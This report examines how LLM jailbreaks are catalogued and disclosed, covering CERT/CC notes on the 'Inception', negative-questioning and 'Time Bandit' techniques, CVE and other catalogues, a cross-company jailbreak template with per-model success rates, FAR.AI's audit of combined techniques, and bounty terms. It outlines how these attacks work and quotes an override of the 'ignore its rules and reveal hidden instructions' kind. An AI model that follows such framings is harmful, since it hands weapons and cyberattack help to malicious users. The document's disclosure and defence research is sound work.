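Checking a figure like that 99 percent requires knowing which technique it refers to. The software industry identifies vulnerabilities by public numbers, and in 2025 CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon center that mediates disclosures, tried the same for jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on April 25, gives one number, VU#667211, to two techniques that worked on services from many companies.

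### One number for two techniques

In the first technique, which its finder named "Inception," the user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario, then moves to a second scenario inside it where the model acts as if it had no safeguards. CERT/CC doesn't name the second technique, which could be called negative questioning. In it, the user asks how the model should *not* reply to a request, then switches between ordinary and forbidden questions.

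CERT/CC lists eight services as vulnerable to Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. It lists all but Meta AI as vulnerable to negative questioning. Almost identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a "systemic weakness." This is good evidence that the techniques transfer, but the services could have failed for different reasons.

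Below the description, the note has an entry for each company that CERT/CC notified, with a separate status for Inception (VU#667211.1) and negative questioning (VU#667211.2).

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Inception | Negative questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Not affected | Unknown |
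| Meta | March 18 | 38 | Unknown | Unknown |
| X | April 8 | 17 | Unknown | Unknown |

These entries don't match the description above them. Microsoft has no entry, although CERT/CC lists Copilot as vulnerable to both techniques. The companies marked "unknown" all run services that CERT/CC describes as vulnerable to at least one technique. "Unknown" seems to mean only that the company sent no statement.

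CERT/CC published a reply from only one company, DeepSeek. The report had apparently included what looked like DeepSeek's system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek answered that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability," and said it would keep improving the model's protections.

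DeepSeek may well have been right about the leak, since models often invent such text. But it did not deny that the technique got past its safeguards, and it came close to admitting this by calling the technique a traditional jailbreak. The "not affected" status therefore records DeepSeek's view that the report did not describe a vulnerability. Readers would naturally take the status to mean that Inception fails on DeepSeek, but CERT/CC's own list contradicts that.

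The "Solution" field is no clearer. CERT/CC writes that various companies have provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it doesn't say which companies, when they made the changes or whether anyone tested the changes on new variants.

CERT/CC also publishes the note as a file for security software to read. That format allows only "affected" and "not affected," so the structured data omits every company with an unknown status. Only DeepSeek remains, marked as not affected by Inception. The structured data therefore lists two jailbreaks but no service on which either works.

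### Time Bandit: one product and two ways in

Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published a note on a jailbreak of a single product. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), numbered VU#733789, describes "Time Bandit," in which the user sets the conversation in a historical period and gradually moves to forbidden subjects. The user can set the period directly or through ChatGPT's web search. SC Media reports that the finder discovered the technique in November 2024 and turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16 and published the note 45 days later.

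This note has more technical detail than the April one. CERT/CC reproduced the attack several times and saw ChatGPT remove the user's message for violating its policies, then answer it anyway. This is useful to a developer because it suggests that one safeguard detected the request but did not stop the model from replying. CERT/CC also found that the attack worked better with settings in the 1800s or 1900s.

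The status data has the same problem as in April. CERT/CC writes that OpenAI has mitigated the vulnerability and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, but its vendor entry lists OpenAI's status as "unknown" and says CERT/CC has received no statement. In the quotation, the spokesperson thanks the finder and describes OpenAI's general aims but doesn't mention a specific change.

The two notes also divide techniques differently. The January number appears to cover two ways of starting one technique, Time Bandit, while the April number covers two separate techniques, Inception and negative questioning. Time Bandit and Inception have different numbers, although the same person reported them and both begin with an imagined setting and then bring in forbidden subjects. Inception has at least as much in common with Time Bandit as it has with negative questioning. A CERT/CC number therefore identifies a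 case that CERT/CC handled, which may cover part of a family, a whole family or several families.

### Why CVE has little room for jailbreaks

Neither note includes a CVE number. The CVE Program does not exclude AI, and its rules forbid anyone who assigns numbers from basing that decision solely on the type of technology. The program also does not exclude services that run only on a company's own computers, and the 2024 edition of its rules has a tag for records that cover only such services.

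A jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability. CVE defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and adds that it can be a set of conditions that lets someone violate a security policy. A chatbot that explains how to make a drug has not exposed anyone's data or stopped working. A finder could argue that the company's rules about harmful content are a security policy, but the company could reply that they are a content policy.

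Under the current CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, and that includes getting past a safety classifier that estimates how likely an answer is to be harmful. The rules make an exception for a specific flaw in how the detector was built. The false annotations that got past Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 might have qualified, but a clever rewording probably would not. The 2024 edition gave a different example of an exception, in which a product fails to detect a specific pattern it claims to detect. Under that wording, a company that said it could detect a named jailbreak might have received a CVE number each time someone found a variant it missed.

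The product's maker usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE number, if it has the authority to assign them. OpenAI has this authority, but its policy excludes ChatGPT jailbreaks because it doesn't cover jailbreaks and generally doesn't cover flaws on OpenAI's own servers (OpenAI, 2025). The policy directs people to other channels for jailbreaks. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic gained the same authority over its own software and services in July 2026.

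OpenAI's refusal doesn't have to be final. If a flaw is already public and the maker has announced in advance that it won't assign a number, CVE's rules require an organization higher in the program to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If a good-faith effort can't settle that question, the rules favor assigning a number so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. A finder who challenged the refusal would have some support in these rules, though the passage on imperfect detection would weaken their case.

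Even if a request succeeded, the family would get several numbers. Products that don't share vulnerable code should have different numbers, and two flaws should share a number if the maker can't tell whether it could fix them independently. Under these rules, the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's April note would get at least eight numbers (one per service) and at most 15 (eight for Inception and seven for negative questioning). The total would be slightly lower if Copilot and ChatGPT failed because they shared a model.

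The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed members on which AI problems should get a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results," according to minutes from January (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook, and minutes record its view that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) starts from a doubt about whether the program is ready to record AI flaws adequately.

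NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case against assigning CVEs to AI models. It proposes asking whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It argues that a jailbroken model is doing what its training prepared it to do, and that the fault lies with an application that failed to detect or limit the prompt. It allows a possible exception for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned.

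The argument is persuasive for a company that builds an application on someone else's model, because that company can add filters and access controls. It is weaker for ChatGPT or Claude, where one company runs both the model and the application and nobody else can fix either. NVIDIA's second question also weakens part of its conclusion, because if a jailbreak affects nearly every model, a separate identifier for each model adds little, but a single identifier for the technique could still be useful.

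A 2026 pilot gives AI companies a larger role in CVE but makes no provision for jailbreaks of their own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that an official at the US agency that funds the program called in April for AI companies to be better represented. CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which such companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their AI systems find in other suppliers' software. The companies must validate each finding, check for duplicates and leave the numbering to the supplier if it has its own numbering authority. They are also expected to help a supplier who asks whether to guard against a much broader class of input than the one reported, which would be a good practice for jailbreaks too.

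### Lists of weaknesses, attacks and risks

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weakness types, seems a better place for a jailbreak family. The nearest entry is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from developer instructions. MITRE maintains the list, and an AI working group reviews proposed entries on AI, according to Cisco.

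According to the entry's guidance, if the main concern is jailbreaking, the root cause may be a different weakness. This makes sense for a request to explain a weapon, because the model can fail to refuse even when it correctly identifies which text came from the user. But the entry also lists training that did not account for malicious inputs as a possible source of the weakness it describes, which is close to Wei and colleagues' explanation of jailbreaks.

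Twenty-nine CVE records cite CWE-1427, and two from November 2026 are examples of the kind of prompt attack that does receive a CVE identifier. In one, a user could tell the chat assistant in REMS, a monitoring product, to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The other lists the affected releases of DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source tool, up to 2.52.0, and gives 2.53.0 as the fixed release. Both records identify a product, its versions and a recognizable security failure.

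CVE could therefore list some uses of a jailbreak technique and not others. If Policy Puppetry exposed the hidden instructions of a particular application, that application could get a CVE number, as REMS did. A search of CVE for the technique would then return a few applications that leaked their instructions, but not the chatbots that gave harmful answers.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, rather than flaws in particular products. Its closest entry to a jailbreak family covers jailbreaking language models in general. OWASP, a nonprofit whose volunteers write security guidance, publishes a similarly broad Top 10 list of risks for language models, which includes prompt injection. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, is building a classification of AI failures by the stage of development at which they arise. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*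 counts all three among the "constructive efforts" to fill the gap left by CVE.

ATLAS and OWASP help people agree on vocabulary and plan tests, but their entries are too broad to identify a family. For example, Crescendo, Skeleton Key and Inception would all fall under jailbreaking in ATLAS. Neither catalogue tracks whether a technique still works on a given model, and neither needs to, because an attack method or a type of risk doesn't disappear when one company fixes its product. AVID is more specific, since a contributor can report a failure and name the system where it occurred, but readers can't tell from that report whether the system still fails.

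### Lists of submissions and news

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, records jailbreaks in much more detail. Each entry in its *Public Disclosures* describes one submission that the program accepted and chose to publish, and gives a severity, the models affected and a maximum score. The list divides techniques finely. Among ten of its entries, four disguise the request as some kind of story: an interactive tale with a choice of pages, a screenplay, a storytelling prototype and a narrative about preserving knowledge for the future. Someone who defined families by mechanism might well combine these four.

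All ten entries describe attacks on multiple models and have "prompt injection" in the "boundary" field, although the guidance for CWE-1427 treats jailbreaking as possibly a different problem. Anyone moving records from one catalogue to the other would have to decide which catalogue's terms to use.

The list has no field for recording a fix. SecurityWeek retried some encoding jailbreaks of GPT-4o that a Mozilla researcher had made public. They no longer worked, and SecurityWeek inferred that OpenAI had patched them. That may be true, but the retest covered only the published examples.

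The OECD's AI incident monitor builds its entries from news articles. Its entry *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* classes the jailbreak as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, because the coverage reported no actual harm. The page labels both the summary and the reason for the classification as AI-generated.

The entry lists industries, types of possible harm and the people who might be affected, but it doesn't give each model's status or have a field for fixes. Its list of affected companies includes Google DeepMind, which Anil and colleagues left out of their comparison, but omits Meta and Mistral, whose models were vulnerable. This makes the entry a poor source for deciding whom to warn, though it is useful for finding news about a jailbreak.

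### One technique in eight catalogues

Negative questioning is a good technique to trace because two catalogues, CERT/CC and 0DIN, already describe something like it. The 0DIN entry covers an attack in which the user asks what a person should avoid doing to stay within the law, which gets the model to list the forbidden steps. The table shows how each of the eight catalogues records this technique or would probably record it.

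| Catalogue | Where negative questioning belongs | Status for each model | Effect of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | The second half of VU#667211 | By company only, and "unknown" for all seven | CERT/CC can update the status, but the number stays |
| CVE | No number in CERT/CC's note, and OpenAI's policy excludes it | A record would list affected products and versions | A record would list the fixed version |
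| CWE | Perhaps CWE-1427, perhaps a weakness not yet listed | None | None, since the type of weakness remains |
| ATLAS | Jailbreaking in general | None | None, since attackers can still try it elsewhere |
| OWASP | Probably prompt injection | None | None |
| AVID | A contributor could report it as a failure | A report could name the system | The report would remain as a record of the failure |
| 0DIN | A close relative has its own entry | Lists the models affected | No field for a fix |
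| OECD | Probably a hazard, if the press covered it | None | No field for a fix |

CVE is the only catalogue with a good way to record that a particular version is safe, but it is also the least likely to accept the technique. Its method depends on version numbers that customers can see. A company can change a chatbot's filters without changing the model's name, so chatbots have no obvious equivalent of "fixed in version 2.53.0".

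CERT/CC has the most suitable structure, with a number, a part for each technique and a place for each company's status. Its two notes show that this structure is of little use if nobody resolves the "unknown" statuses. CVE has faced the same problem. Under its rules, an "unknown" status should become "affected" or "unaffected" within a reasonable time, with exceptions such as when nobody has investigated the product.

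### Where one family ends and another begins

The two versions of negative questioning also show why families are hard to count. The version CERT/CC recorded asks the model how it should not reply, and the version 0DIN recorded asks which actions a person should not take. The two prompts share few words, but both get the forbidden content by asking for its opposite.

A program can quickly group jailbreaks in a catalogue by wording, and two people who group them this way will usually get the same answer. Grouping by wording works for a template that people copy with small changes. It fails for adversarial suffixes, where one search program produces strings with nothing visibly in common. It also encourages a new entry for every paraphrase, and a bounty program makes this problem worse because finders have a financial reason to present a variation as a new technique.

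Grouping by mechanism comes closer to what people mean by a family. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) propose classifying prompts by how they manipulate the model, not by the harm they cause. Each prompt goes into exactly one category, and fixed rules determine when to split a category. The researchers argue that when categories overlap, people label the same prompt differently, organizations can't reliably compare results, and developers can't show that a fix covers a stable class of attacks instead of a few templates.

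Assigning each prompt to a single category makes counting easy but works badly for prompts that combine techniques. HiddenLayer's Policy Puppetry template, for example, would be counted under only one of the techniques it uses. Maple and colleagues include a category for composite prompts and list newer compound attacks as future work. Giving each attack several labels, as Hong and colleagues' review does, is better for a catalogue, because a reader may search for any of the techniques. Exclusive categories are better for a benchmark, where each prompt should count once.

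Maple and colleagues also exclude conversations of more than one turn, so their scheme doesn't cover Crescendo or the full version of negative questioning, which switches between ordinary and forbidden questions. It might cover the 0DIN version of negative questioning, because that description mentions only one request. Applied strictly, the exclusion could therefore separate two jailbreaks that rely on the same trick.

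Researchers can also be wrong about the mechanism. A catalogue entry written in 2024 would probably have defined many-shot jailbreaking by its invented conversations full of harmful answers. After Kim and colleagues' results with harmless filler, editors would have had to widen the entry to cover long prompts generally or create a second one. Fixes that companies had reported for the original entry might not have covered the wider one.

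Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, group jailbreaks by the safeguard they get past. They sort safeguards by whether they check the request or the answer, and whether they look for particular words or for intent, which gives four groups. They wrote 13 techniques, each aimed at one group, and ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Techniques aimed at word checks on requests had a success rate of 13 percent, compared with 72 to 79 percent for techniques aimed at checks on answers, counting partly harmful answers as partial successes.

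This grouping is the most useful one for a developer because it shows where to work. It would put Crescendo with other attacks that depend on a filter reading one message at a time, and a single change could weaken them all. It also matches CVE's rule of counting flaws by whether the maker can fix them independently. But Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could not see the companies' safeguards and had to assume that the four checks existed. If a technique aimed at the answer check succeeds, the check may be weak or the company may not have one.

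The same technique could also fall into different groups at different companies, because a prompt that gets past a request filter at one might exploit a gap in safety training at another. Each company would also have to sort its list again after rebuilding its safeguards. Mechanism is therefore the better basis for a public record that several companies share, and each company can note privately which of its safeguards failed.

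### Duplicates, splits and combinations

Someone has to correct any grouping later, and CVE has the most developed rules for doing so. An organization can merge two records by rejecting the redundant number and explaining why, or split one record into several. When a fix is incomplete, the organization can treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep it under the old number.

Most jailbreak fixes leave some variants working, so a catalogue would constantly have to choose between giving those variants new numbers and keeping the old number open. If every leftover variant got a new number, a company that fixed a family in five steps would appear to have had more flaws than a company that did nothing. If the old number stayed open until no variant worked, it might never close. For a family, a dated success rate would be more informative than a label of open or closed.

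Duplicate reports are already a burden for ordinary software flaws. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July described repeated reports, false positives and findings made up by AI tools. Checking whether two software reports describe the same bug often means comparing the faulty code. For jailbreaks, the editor has to judge whether two prompts work in the same way, which can be hard even for researchers with access to a model's internal state.

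Under CVE's rules, conditions that cause a vulnerability only when they occur together count as one vulnerability. Two jailbreak techniques that each failed alone but succeeded together would therefore look like a single new flaw. With 20 known techniques there are 190 possible pairs, so numbering every pair that works could soon produce a list too long to use. A speaker at the July forum argued that CVE records should do more to show how separate flaws combine into one attack. For jailbreaks, linking the two techniques' records would preserve that information without a new number.

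Records already link to one another in a limited way. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record cites both CWE-1427 and a second weakness, the acceptance of untrusted data along with trusted data. A jailbreak record could cite several techniques in the same way. CERT/CC made this harder by putting two techniques under one number, VU#667211, because anyone who wants to cite only negative questioning has to know that it is the second part of that record.

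### New identifiers or existing ones

Zafran, which sells security software, argues that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems slows the whole process from discovery to fix. If every researcher describes an attack differently, it is harder to write detection rules, design mitigations or set deadlines for a fix. The confusion over jailbreak names, such as Skeleton Key's change of name, supports the claim that descriptions are inconsistent. A permanent identifier would at least let a company search for earlier reports and retests.

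The best argument against new identifiers is that giving a jailbreak family a number doesn't define which jailbreaks belong to it. When two organizations refer to the same CVE number, they can usually check that they mean the same code. With a number for "fictional scenarios," one might mean only the Inception jailbreak and the other every jailbreak that uses a story. A company that had fixed only Inception could then truthfully report a fix under that number, and its customers could reasonably believe that the fix covered every story-based jailbreak. A new scheme would also compete with at least eight existing catalogues, and someone would have to pay staff to merge duplicates and chase companies for status updates.

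One speaker at the CVE forum described the program as a solution to a naming problem, and existing schemes could solve most of that problem for jailbreaks. CERT/CC can already assign a number to a technique that affects many companies, notify those companies and publish their replies. It could use one number per technique, link it to the numbers of related techniques and to the broader entry in ATLAS, and replace "unknown" with the date and result of the latest test on each model. CVE could keep covering cases where a technique exposes data or takes control of a particular application.

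This would take a lot of work from CERT/CC, and companies would need to cooperate far more than they did in April 2025, when only one of the seven it notified replied. A new organization without CERT/CC's standing would probably find it harder to get answers. If companies did begin to reply and CERT/CC received more reports than it could handle, a dedicated identifier would be easier to justify, and its designers would have real records to learn from.

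## A jailbreak template that crossed companies, 2025–2026: where to report it

In September 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper found a jailbreak that would be hard to place in any of these catalogues because it consisted entirely of techniques that other people had already published. He works at the AI safety nonprofit MATS and was building a research tool to generate training examples for systems that monitor AI agents. He planned to release the tool's code, and on September 9 he wondered whether someone could misuse one of its prompts. He pasted the prompt into a chatbot, made a few small changes and got a template that would take any harmful request. Making it work reliably on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, he had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models without adjustment.

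He began reporting the template to companies that month. In 2026, he published results for each model and named the general techniques, but withheld the template.

### Nearly every request on some models, none on others

For the published results, Barton-Cooper tested 23 models from seven providers, not including OpenAI, with 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He sent each request on its own and inside the template. Where a model allowed it, he ran the test once with little or no reasoning and once with a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, and he counted only scores of 1 as successes. The table gives the template's attack success rate, in percent, on ten of the models.

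| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 99.4 | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 91.6 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 20.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 15.6 | 2.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 0 | 0.6 |
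| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |

Models from the same company could differ as much as models from rivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request, while three newer Claude models answered none. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick answered 99.4 percent of the requests, but with Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's filters blocked 114 of the 179 prompts at minimum reasoning and all of them at high reasoning. Changing only the reasoning setting took Kimi K2.5 from almost complete failure to resist the jailbreak to moderate resistance. A developer who received a report with only the model's name might therefore have been unable to reproduce the problem.

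These results come from a single run, and about 1 percent of the apparent successes were borderline. None of the five apparent successes on Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning was clean. A biologist at the biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok models. Some were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but the biologist judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous subjects.

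When the requests were sent on their own, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of them, mostly on the grounds that the information was public, but it answered none inside the template. The template therefore made that model or its classifiers more cautious, presumably because it looked like an attack.

### No single family was the flaw

The template had six components. Barton-Cooper removed them one at a time and repeated the test on some of the models with reasoning off. Removing one component cut the success rate from 100 percent to about 2 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from about 96 percent to 47 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of the six components made a large difference on at least one model, but the sixth, which he had expected to matter, made no difference on any. Removing a component also shortens the prompt, which may explain part of the effect. He did not repeat this test on the newest models.

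Suppose he had reported the template as another example of the family its most important component belongs to. Anthropic would have nearly solved the problem on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by blocking that technique, but Gemini 2.5 Pro might still have answered almost half of the requests after Google blocked it. The flaw was the combination of techniques, and each model was vulnerable to a somewhat different part of it.

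Wei and colleagues showed in 2023 that techniques can work far better together than alone. Barton-Cooper found that the components that matter most can differ between companies' models. A private report on a template like this should therefore include the whole template and, for each model, the results of removing each component. Developers can use those results to decide what to work on first and to avoid assuming that a competitor's fix will work for them.

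In public, he numbered the components in these results instead of naming them, so that readers could see that no single technique explains the attack but couldn't learn which ones matter most. He was unsure whether even this was safe, since results for each model also show attackers where to try first. He published because every technique was already public and because he thought defenders and policymakers needed to know how uneven the safeguards were. Someone else had independently written a similar prompt that worked on GPT-5.2, which weakens the case for keeping the general idea secret, but not the case for withholding a tested template that anyone could paste.

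### FAR.AI's audit of combined techniques

Barton-Cooper took apart one working prompt, whereas FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, wrote software that builds prompts by combining known techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) draws on 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request, and the rest strengthen the prompt, disguise it or follow up on the model's answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

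The researchers tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced tester. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five subject areas. If it worked on at least half of the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 more. If it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in at least one area.

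| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The tester's experience mattered a great deal. For Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones.

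The results for Grok 4.5 also show that retesting a single reported prompt can be misleading. Barton-Cooper's template drew one partly complete harmful answer from the model in 358 attempts. FAR.AI found hundreds of other combinations that worked, but anyone who tested only the template would have concluded that SpaceXAI had dealt with the problem. The two tests used different requests and scoring, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

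A fix may also cover a subject instead of a technique. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. The other subjects were about as exposed on Grok 4.5 as before, or more so. Barton-Cooper noticed that the visible reasoning of newer Grok models often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before a refusal. SpaceXAI had apparently added a safeguard for biology that did little to stop jailbreaks for cyberattacks or explosives.

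Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published techniques before testing them because they expected companies to have patched widely circulated prompts. They think the underlying mechanism carries over to new models. But some developers don't patch even the exact text. FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* that an older bypass worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attempts is good evidence that universal jailbreaks of this kind are rare for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But at 95 percent confidence, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or roughly 300,000 jailbreaks in a space of 100 million combinations. The audit also left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a model with no universal jailbreak in its tests "is not certified secure." Five days after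 that announcement, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, pointed to a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The numbers for the two weaker models may be too low. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, the automated graders had missed 24 percent of the real successes and wrongly counted 2 percent of the failures as successes. The graders did not check whether the answers were accurate. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the audit was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, since jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection to the count is fair, but it is weaker against the comparison, because all four companies' models received the same requests. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, so it is not entirely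 an outsider.

Before publishing, FAR.AI gave frontier companies an unredacted version. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13 and published on July 29, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days to act on those results. The public version leaves out the details of successful jailbreaks. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established researchers can request those details.

### Where a finder can send a report

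FAR.AI's staff know people at most of the leading companies. Barton-Cooper had to work out for himself where to send his template, and used both official channels and informal contacts. In October 2025, he emailed the address that SpaceXAI (then called xAI) gives for reporting problems with its models, and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. He received only an automated reply. Grok models later became much more resistant to the template, but SpaceXAI has never confirmed whether his report contributed to the change.

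The table gives the terms in force in mid-2026, according to the companies' own pages and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August survey. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | Accepted applicants | Nondisclosure agreement; reward of $50,000 |
| Anthropic's private bounty | Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invited participants | Nondisclosure agreement that also covers fixed jailbreaks |
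| Anthropic's cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No nondisclosure agreement and no payment |
| Anthropic's address for model problems | Any jailbreak | Anyone | Outside the public bounty, so no reward under it |
| Google's in-product feedback | Individual harmful answers | Any user | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Problems with its models | Anyone | Outside its bounty program |

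OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), dated July 9, doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into a continuing private program. The program covers only the models and the biology challenge that OpenAI specifies. But anyone can join a separate bounty for prompts that extract users' sensitive data from ChatGPT, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

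Anthropic likewise runs an invitation-only program for jailbreaks involving the most dangerous weapons and an open one for those involving cyberattacks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic launched the open program when it made the model available again after the US government's order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between the programs better than the severity of the risk does. The timing supports their view, but Anthropic could also reasonably be more careful with biological weapons because their targets can't be patched like software.

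They also write that people outside the bounty programs have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. That slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose public bounty terms, dated May 7, 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. In the same terms, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith. Because the program excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether that promise protects people who test them.

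Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, according to the August survey. Google directs users to feedback buttons and a form for reporting unlawful content. These options might be enough to report one bad answer, but they give the user no way to explain a technique. Google also doesn't guarantee that it will act on a report.

Most of the industry offers even less. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Thirty-six percent had no reporting channel, and only 18 percent mentioned AI problems. Companies were more willing to accept reports of attacks on their own property than of attacks that could mainly hurt other people. Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted them as eligible vulnerabilities, while nine of ten accepted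 model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model.

Piao and colleagues could count only what companies wrote down, and they had only a partial view of private programs. A company that doesn't mention jailbreaks may still accept a report about one. The data ends in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber program. Many of the 264 companies build products on someone else's model and may not be able to fix a jailbreak themselves. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use.

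### What the nondisclosure agreements cover

A nondisclosure agreement can stop a finder from publishing a dangerous prompt before the company has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that purpose. In its public bounty terms, Anthropic similarly asks finders to coordinate publication so that they don't harm its services, customers or others. It also limited its private program to invited participants so that it could respond to them promptly, as it explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

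The private agreements restrict disclosure much more than a temporary embargo would. Anthropic's, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," to outsiders unless the company expressly agrees. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither agreement, as quoted, gives a date after which the finder may speak.

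When a family of jailbreaks works on several companies' models, the bigger problem is telling the other companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, bounty program agreements don't clearly allow a participant to report the same jailbreak to anyone else. If Barton-Cooper had joined a program and submitted his template to one company, he might have had to choose between breaking a contract and leaving several other companies uninformed. The contract might even have restricted what he could say about a combination of techniques that were already public.

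Anthropic's public terms are better on this point, though not perfect. Anthropic lets finders report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations, but also asks them not to reveal a flaw in its systems to any third party without written confirmation. A finder could probably satisfy both clauses by telling Google that a template works on Gemini without mentioning Claude. It would be simpler if Anthropic wrote this down for jailbreaks in every subject, as it has for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

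Publishing the full prompt after one company fixes a jailbreak could still help attackers, because a competitor's model may remain vulnerable or the fix may block the reported template but not close variants. This is a better argument for lasting secrecy than Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, but it supports withholding the prompt, not concealing that the jailbreak existed or how long the company took to respond.

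Their own proposal sets roughly the same limit. An agreement would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected companies. Companies would publish their standards for grading severity, and an independent expert would ideally hear appeals. Companies now grade the reports themselves, often by standards that finders can't see, even though a successful universal jailbreak is bad publicity for them.

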